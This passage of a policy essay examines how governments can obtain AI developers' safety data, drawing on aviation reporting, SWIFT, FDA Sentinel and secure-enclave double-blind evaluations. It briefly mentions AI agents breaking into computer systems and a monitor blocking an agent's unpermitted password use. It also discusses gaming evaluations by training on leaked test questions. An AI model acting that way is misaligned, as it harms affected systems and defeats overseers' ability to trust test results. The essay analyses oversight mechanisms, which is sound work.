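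The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, began to collect the reports instead. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account with contact details on a separate strip. NASA's analysts may use the strip to call the reporter with questions before returning it as proof of the report. They then remove identifying details and add the report to a public database. The FAA pays for most of this but does not learn who wrote the reports.

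FAA rules limit how the agency can use the safety reports that pilots send to NASA, and they give those pilots limited immunity. The agency may not use a report, or information derived from one, in enforcement. If it learns of the violation from another source, it can still record a finding against the pilot. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent and does not show that the pilot is unfit to fly, and the FAA has found no violation by the same pilot in the previous five years. Reports of accidents and crimes are not protected, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached.

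NASA says that it has never breached a reporter's confidentiality, and its alerts have led to many corrections of charts, procedures and equipment. But the reports cannot be used to measure how often something happens, because a rise in reports of near-collisions may mean only that more pilots are reporting them. NASA therefore surveyed roughly 25,000 airline pilots by telephone between 2001 and 2004. In 2007 it refused to release the results to a news agency, partly because they might harm public confidence in the airlines, and agreed to release them only after Congress objected. A neutral body that is good at protecting the people who report to it may also want to protect the industry.

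The FAA also runs the Aviation Safety Action Program with the airlines. Employees report to a committee with one member each from the airline, the union and the FAA, who must agree on how to handle each report. The airline usually keeps the reports. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA imposes no fine or suspension and the airline promises not to discipline the employee. The committee rejects reports that involve crime, drugs, alcohol, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

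The US Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed this programme in *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009) and found that vague guidance had allowed inconsistent use and possible abuse, and that the FAA could not combine the reports to find national trends. The agency had therefore given up penalties in exchange for data it could not fully analyse. The arrangement was also fragile, and in 2008 the pilots' programmes at American Airlines and Delta lapsed after the airlines and unions failed to agree on discipline.

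Airlines themselves can report violations under a separate scheme, the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program. An airline that reports a violation before the FAA discovers it, stops it at once and fixes the cause normally gets a letter instead of a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It told the FAA it had stopped the violation, but it flew the same aircraft on another 1,451 flights before completing the checks. The FAA's main maintenance inspector for the airline knew about this. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine only in 2008, after other inspectors had taken the case to Congress.

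The inspector general's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines and Use of Regulatory Partnership Programs* (2008) criticised an overly collaborative relationship between Southwest Airlines and the FAA office that supervised it. The office had repeatedly accepted Southwest's disclosures without making sure the airline had fixed the underlying problems. The inspector general recommended that a second official review each disclosure.

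### Whether the aviation trade would work for AI

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous by removing the name and airline from a report of a missed altitude, because hundreds of crews could have written it. Anonymity is harder to offer AI developers because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. Any of them would recognise OpenAI in an anonymous account of agents breaking into Hugging Face. Removing enough detail to hide the company would often also remove what others could learn from the report.

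A promise not to punish also has little value where few punishments exist. Pilots fear the FAA because it can end their careers. An American AI developer that reports a dangerous test result has usually broken no federal safety rule. It is more likely to worry about lawsuits, lost customers and new legislation, which a regulator cannot protect it from. The European Commission has more to offer, because it can fine developers for breaking safety rules. Competition also discourages developers from reporting, since explaining how they fixed a weakness may save their rivals months of work, whereas a pilot loses nothing when another airline's crews learn from a mistake.

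For these reasons, the airlines' disclosure scheme is a closer comparison than the pilots', and its record with Southwest is less encouraging. An agency that supervises five developers will deal with the same few people constantly. If it punishes a developer after a voluntary report, it could lose a fifth of its voluntary reports, so its officials will be tempted to accept assurances that a problem is fixed.

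A version for individual employees might work better, because the large developers have thousands of engineers and removing names could hide who wrote a report even if everyone could guess the company. But engineers mostly fear being fired or sued by their employer. Only a whistleblower law or a promise from the employer can remove that fear, and an employer can withdraw its promise, as the disputes of 2008 showed.

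The 10-day deadline carries over easily. OpenAI might have reported the Medicare break-in weeks earlier if the delay had cost it some legal protection.

### Protection for companies that share cyber threats

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from being sued for sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack came from or the software flaw it exploited, with the government or other companies. To be protected, a company must follow the Act's procedures, which include removing irrelevant personal information. The Act also exempts the indicators from freedom-of-information requests and bars regulators from using them to take action against a company's lawful activities, though regulators may still use them when writing cybersecurity rules.

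The protection covers sharing information, but the company remains liable for the event itself. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's network, the agent's developer could report the flaw it had used under this protection, but the hospital could still sue the developer over the break-in. The public therefore gives up fairly little. However, the Act would not cover most evaluation data. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon does not describe a threat to a computer system.

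Even with this protection, companies and agencies shared less over time. The Homeland Security Department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators passing through the government's automated system fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major contributor stopped taking part.

Congress has also made the protection less dependable. It let the Act expire on 30 September 2025, revived it in November, and in early 2026 extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies that share indicators after that date are protected only if Congress has extended the Act again. A developer that expects to share data for years cannot rely much on protection that Congress renews a few months at a time.

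### Nuclear knowledge for a safer model

Information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret by law in the United States, so an AI developer cannot properly test on its own whether its model reveals any. In April 2024 Anthropic began letting the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, test its model Claude in a top-secret computing environment. The two then developed a classifier that sorts conversations with Claude into worrying and harmless ones. Anthropic described the work in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025) and an accompanying technical post.

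NNSA supplied a list of signs that distinguish a dangerous conversation from an innocent one on a topic such as reactors or nuclear medicine. It prepared the list in a form that Anthropic's engineers could use outside classified systems. Anthropic supplied the model and the engineers, and wrote more than 300 artificial conversations to test the classifier. It had to invent them because NNSA could not share its secret test questions and Anthropic would not share its users' conversations.

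In the test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic put its overall accuracy at about 96 percent. All the errors were therefore missed harmful conversations, and if h is the harmful share of the test,

0.052 × h = 0.04

which makes h roughly three-quarters. That leaves only about 75 harmless conversations. A classifier that wrongly flagged 2 percent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 75. In real use, almost every conversation about nuclear subjects is harmless, and the same classifier would raise 20,000 false alarms in a million of them.

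Anthropic then ran the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. It caught some of the company's own testers, who did not know about the classifier. It also flagged harmless conversations when events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, and Anthropic used another automatic review to identify these. The company said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build something similar.

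Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, questioned the project in Wired in October 2025. She argued that if a model's training data contained no nuclear secrets, its failure to reveal any is little evidence of how good the tests were. Her criticism is reasonable for the NNSA's tests of Claude, but it matters less for the classifier, which is meant to detect people seeking help with nuclear weapons, whether or not the model could give it.

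The exchange worked because each side had something the other could not obtain, and neither had to hand over its most sensitive records. This also makes it a limited precedent for getting data. NNSA learned how Claude responded to NNSA's own questions and helped make a product safer, but it did not receive real users' conversations from Anthropic.

### Executive Order 14409

Under section 3 of President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the government offers developers classified knowledge, confidentiality and some influence over who gets advanced models early. In return, it asks for early access to the models. The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

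Under Section 3(a), agencies must develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may learn something valuable about its model but has no right to the result. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help design a biological virus would not be covered.

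Under section 3(b) of the order, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered and can give the government access for up to 30 days. The 30-day period ends at the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come before the public release that news reports usually count from. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that gave access for a single day would have taken part.

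The access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The requirements on use could include a limit like the one that cut the price from $7 million to $3 million in the invented example, but the order leaves the details to a later framework. Under Section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need to rely on a contract or another law.

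Nothing in the order protects a developer that reports its own agents' misconduct. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors would normally have to prove intent, so a developer faces little risk of prosecution for an accident, but its lawyers will probably still advise caution about reporting one.

Developers can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners, which get covered models early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could find and repair weaknesses before attackers got the same model. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that this gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access and on what terms, without any criteria for choosing.

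Section 3(c) prevents Section 3 from being used to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models, so the government cannot offer entry to the American market in return for access. It can still apply pressure in other ways. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the export restrictions of June effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market until the company had worked with the government on their security. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would be unwise to assume that refusing has no consequences.

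Supporters mostly praised the order for placing few demands on developers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shortening of the review from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30 a "game changer", because developers could fit it into their other preparations without delaying a release (Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026)). He also said the framework should apply only to large advances in hacking ability. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the rejection of licensing but worried about the government's growing role in picking models and partners (*Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*).

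Others thought the order too weak. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren called it a good start that needed more robust policy behind it. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* described it as an acknowledgement that the administration had to do something, "no matter how timid". *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, instead warns that companies could come to feel obliged to join the voluntary process. The export controls on Anthropic make that warning quite persuasive.

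### What happened after the 60-day deadline

The White House said it had completed the framework by 1 August, as the order required, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a selected group of companies. Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that the White House generally excluded smaller and open-source developers from these discussions.

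Outsiders know the framework's contents only from people who were briefed on it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it defines neither condition clearly. Submitted models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and employees have limited access during the review. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit them as close to release as possible. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open models.

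The limit on employees' access could be the most expensive term for a developer. A company that uses its newest model for its own research might lose much of that use for up to a month, which could cost far more than the staff time in the invented example. In exchange, the public would get some control over internal use. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that most proposals have neglected this use. But the control would come late, because the company's staff may have been using a model for months by the time it is nearly ready for release.

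Companies that were not part of the discussions cannot estimate the costs and risks of joining under terms they have not read, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that they would face a complicated choice. Nolan reports disagreement over the exemption for open models, which spares their developers some regulatory obstacles but could push customers towards closed models that look "government-approved".

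In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other left- and right-leaning groups sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. They accept that some parts may need to stay secret, but argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and help them capture their regulator. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* objects that a hidden process leaves people to suspect cronyism when a model passes and political motives when one fails. Secrecy about the test questions is easy to defend, because a developer could train a model to do well on questions it had seen, but it is harder to justify for the confidentiality terms or the rules for choosing partners.

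The framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Sam Altman said OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". His statement shows that at least one leading developer thought the exchange was worth making, but it doesn't show what officials learned or whether they changed anything.

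In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the NSA director's role in both setting the standard for covered models and deciding which models meet it. It proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would reveal the secret parts of the benchmark.

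Since then, the administration has put much of its public effort into the White House Accord. On 3 December the signatory companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the milestones CNA lists would give the government the auditors' findings.

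### Offers that corrupt oversight

Some offers bring in data but make officials less willing to act on it. A promise of leniency does this when officials make it before they know the facts. The inspector who oversaw Southwest had a strong reason to accept the airline's word that it had fixed the problem, because rejecting it would have exposed his own failure to supervise. A safer promise sets out in advance how much a prompt and complete report will reduce a penalty, applies to every company, and lapses if the violation continues. Someone who did not negotiate with the company should decide whether it has met the terms.

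An exclusive contract ties the government's own services to the company it is supposed to judge. If a ministry ran its benefits system on one developer's model in return for that developer's incident logs, it could not act on a serious incident in those logs without putting the benefits system at risk. The developer's rivals would also have less reason to supply data, because they could not win the contract. Britain has taken a milder version of this risk with its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, which covers both wider use of the company's products in public services and information sharing with UK AISI. The memorandum is not exclusive, and Britain has similar agreements with other developers, so it could more easily do without any one of them. Even so, a critical test result from UK AISI could complicate a deal that another department wants.

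Preferential access is the hardest to police, because it can look like ordinary cooperation. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". A company that does not know exactly what earns favour may try to please officials in ways unrelated to safety, and officials may come to expect this. Published criteria for trusted partners would reduce this problem, provided any company could meet them.

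The reward must also depend on whether the developer supplied the data, not on what the data show. If only developers with reassuring results got early access to government customers, a developer would be better off avoiding any test it might fail.

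## Writing the terms and moving the data safely

After agreeing on a price, a government and a data holder still have to write the terms. An agreement to supply data needs eight clauses. Negotiators do best to settle them in order, because who should see the data depends on what the data are and what officials will do with them.

### The eight clauses

The terms should first list the data that the developer must share. The list can name specific records, such as the transcripts of every hacking test on a model, or a broad category, such as "safety-relevant information". Officials can easily check whether named records have arrived, but a list of named records will miss any new kind of test that the developer invents later. A sensible compromise is to name the records and require the developer to report new kinds of record every quarter. The list was too short if officials first learn of an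 important record from a journalist. Each record should also carry an identifier for the model version it concerns. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that this can be an arbitrary number, which reveals nothing about how the developer built the model.

Reporting deadlines can follow the calendar or an event. Monthly reports suit usage totals, but the deadline for reporting an agent's break-in has to run from the incident. If it runs from the end of the company's investigation, the company controls the deadline, as OpenAI did after the Medicare break-in. Starting it when an employee first records a suspicion will give officials some false alarms. If reports keep arriving too late to inform the decisions they were meant for, the negotiators probably chose the wrong starting point.

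The third choice is the form of the data. Summaries are quick to read and reveal few secrets, but officials must rely on the developer's judgement of what matters. Full transcripts let officials reach their own conclusions but take far longer to read. Boston chose a poor form when it accepted Uber's trip records by ZIP code.

A use limit can list what the government may do with the data or what it may not do. Developers should prefer a list of permitted uses, because nobody can foresee every harmful use. Either list has to bind the whole government, because a testing body's promise that a report will not affect export controls does not stop another department from using the report to set them. If a developer's lawyers start joining technical calls, its engineers have probably stopped trusting the limit.

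The clause on who may read the data can name an agency or particular posts within it. Naming the agency is simpler, but it gives access to everyone who later joins the agency or takes control of it. If a testing body cannot say who has opened a file, it has written this clause too broadly.

Officials like to keep data for "as long as necessary", which can turn out to mean indefinitely. If the terms set a fixed deletion date, somebody has to decide by then whether the data is still needed. Officials may need old results to see whether agents are getting safer, but they can keep the counts for that and delete the transcripts. The clause only works if the testing body keeps track of what it still holds. A court can also override a deletion date. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because publishers suing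 it over copyright wanted them as evidence. The government should therefore promise to tell the developer at once if a court demands its data.

The negotiators have to decide who has the final say over what is published. A developer has good reason to check a draft for trade secrets and for details that would help attackers. If it can also veto conclusions, the public will see mainly those that flatter it. The government can protect the secrets without giving the developer a veto by allowing it a short period to comment, then deciding what to publish.

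Finally, the parties have to agree how either can leave the agreement. A notice period during which reports continue makes it harder for a developer to withdraw as soon as it finds something alarming. Without one, officials may learn of a withdrawal only when a model they never saw goes on sale. The limits on using and storing the data should continue after the agreement ends, or the developer will share little.

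### What the American and British agreements contain

CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, both agreements continue under updated memoranda. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before release, often of models with reduced safeguards, as well as later assessments and joint research. NIST announced that day that they also allow testing in classified settings. Government evaluators give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies.

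According to NIST, OpenAI and Anthropic have both described security improvements they made because of CAISI's research with UK AISI under this arrangement.

Neither CAISI nor the companies have published the texts of their agreements. Outsiders do not know whether developers must give CAISI any records in addition to model access, how early they must provide that access, or how CAISI may use what it learns. They also do not know how long CAISI keeps transcripts, which other agencies may read them, whether a developer can block publication, or how much notice a developer must give before leaving. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions shared datasets, but these are for assessing AI systems and are not the company's own deployment logs.

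Recent events have made two of these gaps more important. CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarises a report by The Information that the administration was planning in October to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. If the agreements let "CAISI" read a developer's transcripts, such moves could give new people access without any change to the wording. CAISI has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Without the agreements' texts, outsiders cannot tell whether a publication clause played a part.

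Britain publishes the memoranda that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the parent department of UK AISI, signs with developers. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues the company's research with UK AISI and mentions using its Economic Index. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is more tentatively worded, and most of its commitments begin with "may". DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) is the most specific of the three.

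| | Anthropic, February 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Usage data from the Economic Index | Possibly a new programme for sharing technical information | Information on capabilities and real-world effects, including signs of faster AI progress |
| Access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" for UK AISI |
| Personal data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None without a separate agreement |
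| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |
| Legally binding | No | No | No |

None of the three sets a deadline for supplying data, a date for deleting it or a notice period, and none lists who may read the data. The detailed agreements between UK AISI and the developers may include these terms, but they are not public. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, one of them provides for shared access to data and joint publications.

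Anthropic already publishes the totals from its Economic Index, so that clause gives Britain little unless it covers more detailed figures. The Australian Government (2026) signed a similar memorandum with the company in April. That memorandum also has no legal effect, but it at least names the sectors the government wants to study: natural resources, agriculture, healthcare and financial services.

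### Bank transfers and the SWIFT agreement

The United States and the European Union have published a much fuller set of terms for a more intrusive kind of data. SWIFT, a cooperative of banks based in Belgium, carries the messages banks use to instruct each other to make payments. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to copy messages from SWIFT's American data centre and searched them for terrorists' payments. The New York Times revealed the programme in 2006. At the end of 2009 SWIFT stopped storing its European messages in the United States, so the Treasury needed European consent to keep getting them.

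The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 by 378 votes to 196. A second, with more safeguards, took effect that August. Under its terms, a search goes through five steps:

1. The Treasury writes a request to SWIFT that names the categories of data, explains why it needs them to fight terrorism and keeps them as narrow as possible. It may not ask for transfers within the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for euro payments in Europe.
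2. The Treasury sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks the request against those conditions. SWIFT has to comply only if Europol approves.
3. SWIFT delivers the messages, and the Treasury stores them apart from its other databases.
4. An analyst who wants to search for someone must already have evidence linking that person to terrorism or its financing. Data mining and automated profiling are forbidden.
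5. Independent overseers, including one whom the European Commission appoints, can review searches as they happen, demand more justification and block any that break the rules.

The Treasury must delete messages within five years unless a search has extracted them, and it may keep extracted ones only as long as they are needed for an investigation or prosecution. Either side can suspend the agreement at once if the other breaches it, or end it with six months' notice. The safeguards continue to cover data the Treasury already has.

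Compliance was weakest at the second step. Europol's Joint Supervisory Body, which monitored the agency's data protection, inspected the first four requests and reported in March 2011 that they were almost identical and too vague to check. Treasury officials had given some Europol staff further details orally, on condition that they took no notes. Europol approved all four requests. It had a reason to be lenient, because European police benefit from the leads the searches produce. A later inspection found that the checks had improved.

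The searches themselves were better controlled. Joint reviews by European and American officials concluded that the Treasury was following the agreement. They also found that overseers had questioned many searches and blocked some, mostly because the search terms were too broad. These objections make the favourable conclusion more believable because they suggest the overseers were examining the searches. But outsiders could not check much of this. When the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, asked to read a report by the supervisory body, Europol refused because the United States had not consented.

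The agreement also could not settle doubts about whether the US was obtaining the same data by other routes. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency was accessing SWIFT's systems directly. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission kept it in force after receiving American assurances and said it had found no evidence of a breach.

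The overseers are the feature most worth copying for AI. A developer could place someone it trusts at the testing body, with the power to stop any search of its transcripts that went beyond the agreed uses. The developer would do better to avoid bulk delivery. SWIFT handed over its messages before anyone had searched them, so the Treasury received the payment records of a great many people with no link to terrorism. The Parliament wanted the searches done in Europe, so that only relevant messages would be sent to the United States. In 2013 the Commission decided against proposing such a system, largely because of its cost and complexity.

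### Sending the question to the data

American drug regulators already had a system of this kind. In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to find a way to monitor the safety of medicines on sale. Insurers and health systems held the records it needed, which show who received a drug and what happened to them afterwards. The FDA's Sentinel system leaves those records where they are and uses distributed queries:

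1. Each insurer copies its records into a common format, with the same tables, columns and codes as every other insurer, and keeps them on its own computers.
2. FDA scientists choose a question, such as how often new users of a drug suffer serious bleeding. A coordinating centre turns it into a program.
3. The centre sends the same program to every participating insurer through a secure portal.
4. Each insurer runs the program on its own records, reviews the output and returns mostly counts, without names.
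5. The centre combines the answers.

If insurer i reports e_i bleeds over t_i days of treatment, the combined rate is

rate = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n) / (t_1 + t_2 + … + t_n)

The FDA used this method after doctors reported many bleeds among patients taking dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding* (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013) compares new users of dabigatran with new users of warfarin, the older drug. The dabigatran group had 16 gastrointestinal bleeds, or 1.6 per 100,000 days of treatment, and the warfarin group had 160, or 3.5 per 100,000 days. Doctors had probably reported so many bleeds because they were paying more attention to a new drug.

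But these rates did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. David Graham and colleagues later compared about 134,000 similar patients aged 65 or over, using records from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. They found that dabigatran caused fewer bleeds in the brain than warfarin but 28 percent more major gastrointestinal bleeds. The difference in age may explain part of the contradiction. To compare the drugs more fairly using only counts, the FDA would have to request them by age, sex and earlier illness, and each division would make the groups smaller and the patients easier to identify.

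A testing body could send a similar query to the five leading AI developers. It might ask how many agent runs each company had in September, and in how many a monitor blocked the agent from using a password it had no permission to use. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as one run. If one counted each command as a run and another counted each whole task, their figures could not be meaningfully combined.

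Sentinel also has the advantage that the insurers holding the data do not make the drugs, whereas an AI developer would be counting its own agents' failures. So although a distributed query protects users' privacy well, it does little to protect officials from a dishonest data holder.

The non-profit research group EleutherAI demonstrated a version for the text that developers use to train models. An evaluator writes a program, and the developer reviews it and may ask for changes. The program then runs on the private training data and returns its results. In the demonstration, the program looked for information about three relatively harmless biological agents.

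### When the tester also has secrets

In EleutherAI's method, the developer sees the question before answering it. That does not matter much in a search of training data, but it can spoil a test of a model. Test questions that reach the developer may end up in the training data of its next model, even by accident, and that model will then score higher than it should. A developer could also prepare for the test on purpose. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars had software that recognised the official emissions test and adjusted the engine's emission controls. Government tests may also contain classified material about weapons or hacking.

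The developer, for its part, does not want to hand over its model's weights, because anyone who had them could run the model. Bucknall and colleagues define this as a *mutual privacy problem*. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the same things in the other direction. There is a mutual privacy problem when

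P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The evaluator and the model's owner each need something that the other wants to hide. The evaluator may need a version without safeguards, or a view of the model's internal workings. The owner wants to be sure that the evaluator stays within the agreed limits. It does not need the test questions themselves, but the easiest way to check is to watch the test, which reveals them.

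Most outside evaluators reach a model through a connection that the developer runs, so they have to trust the developer's promise not to record their questions. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a collection of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private one.

Hiding the questions from the developer can also make a test less effective. After an early outside test of one of its models, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the evaluators find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can help by telling evaluators more about the model, without seeing the test. This would preserve the evaluators' independence, although they might spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

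One remedy is an intermediary that sees both the model and the questions. This needs no new technology, but both sides have to trust the intermediary, and the developer has to give up some control. Most of the technical work instead uses *secure enclaves*, chips that encrypt whatever they are working on so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also produces a digital fingerprint of the software it is running and signs that fingerprint with a secret key the manufacturer built in. A remote user can therefore check which program will receive the data before sending any.

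*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how to test a model this way. The developer and the evaluator start an enclave and each check its fingerprint. The developer then uploads its model in encrypted form, and the evaluator uploads its questions. They also review each other's code. Either side may black out parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out. The test runs once both sides approve it, and the result goes to the side they agreed on.

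Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller commercial models, and announced the pilot on 27 August 2026. The company's account is *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). AVERI, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions on harmful content. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, by OpenMined, the non-profit that developed the software. Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot gives the public evidence about the method but not about how safe Gemini is.

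It went well beyond an earlier trial by UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024. According to OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, that trial used GPT-2, a five-year-old open model, in place of Anthropic's own. The test was five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side risked any secrets.

Google's several roles weaken the guarantee in the 2026 pilot. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model, and its services also verified the fingerprint. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of Gemini's code, because some of it was proprietary. Running the test on another company's cloud would remove part of the problem. The pilot also used a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues consider computing costs a smaller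 obstacle than the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

As a possible next step, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would protect both sides' secrets and prove that a test ran on the right model. The hardware could also prove that a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training.

CAISI did not take part in the Google pilot. In March 2026 it signed its own research agreement with OpenMined to develop private methods of evaluation (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026), but it has announced no results. The work is also meant to inform ways of measuring AI's effects on workers and productivity, which requires real-world data. In principle, an enclave could hold a developer's logs instead of its model. Officials could then search the logs for signs of a particular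 attack without showing the developer what they were looking for, and without reading users' conversations themselves.

### The users in the logs

The people whose conversations are in those logs have no part in the negotiations. In the EU and Britain, data protection law requires a developer to have a legal basis for passing on their personal data. If the developer receives a binding legal demand, its duty to comply can serve as that basis. If it shares the data voluntarily, it will usually have to show that its interests, or the government's, outweigh those of its users, and it normally has to tell users about the sharing.

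In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store communications for the public from voluntarily disclosing the contents of those communications to the government. One exception covers emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. The law is unsettled on how far the Act applies to chatbot conversations, so careful drafters would write an agreement on the assumption that it does.

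Courts can block a disclosure law that demands too much data. In 2018 New York City passed a law requiring home-rental websites to hand over data about all their hosts every month. A federal judge blocked it in January 2019, before it took effect. He found that collecting so many private records, without suspicion or a chance for prior review, probably violated the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

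Removing names does not make a conversation anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, after replacing their names with numbers. Reporters identified one user, a woman in Georgia, from her searches. People tell chatbots far more than they type into a search box, so an agreement should call for counts rather than conversations wherever counts are enough.

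Counts can also reveal information about individuals. Suppose a developer reports only on groups of at least 100. One table shows that 140 employees of a hospital used the developer's chatbot for legal questions. Another, which leaves out the hospital's only chief surgeon, shows 139. Both groups are large enough to report, but anyone who compares the tables learns that the surgeon asked a legal question.

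Statisticians can prevent this by adding a small random number to each count, a method called *differential privacy*. If each person counts only once in a table, the standard version uses random numbers with a typical size (standard deviation) of

√2 / ε

where ε sets the strength of the protection. Taking one person out of the data then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε at 0.5, the typical error is 2.8 and the factor is 1.65. An error of 3 does little harm to a count of 140, but it hides whether the surgeon is in it.

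Each new table about the same people weakens the protection, because the factors multiply. Four tables a year raise the limit to about 7, and twelve raise it to about 400. Officials who want monthly figures must therefore accept more noise or less privacy.

None of this helps if officials use the data to look for people instead of faults in the system. A government that can ask how many users want help with explosives may next want to know who they are. Police can already seek a suspect's conversations through the courts, so testers do not need that power. An agreement should forbid testers to identify users unless someone's life is in immediate danger. If users see safety reporting as surveillance, some will switch to open models on their own computers, where neither the developer nor the government has logs to examine.

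### An illustrative agreement

The agreement below is the author's own illustration, and no government or company has proposed it. It covers deployment data from one large AI developer. "The institute" means the public testing body.

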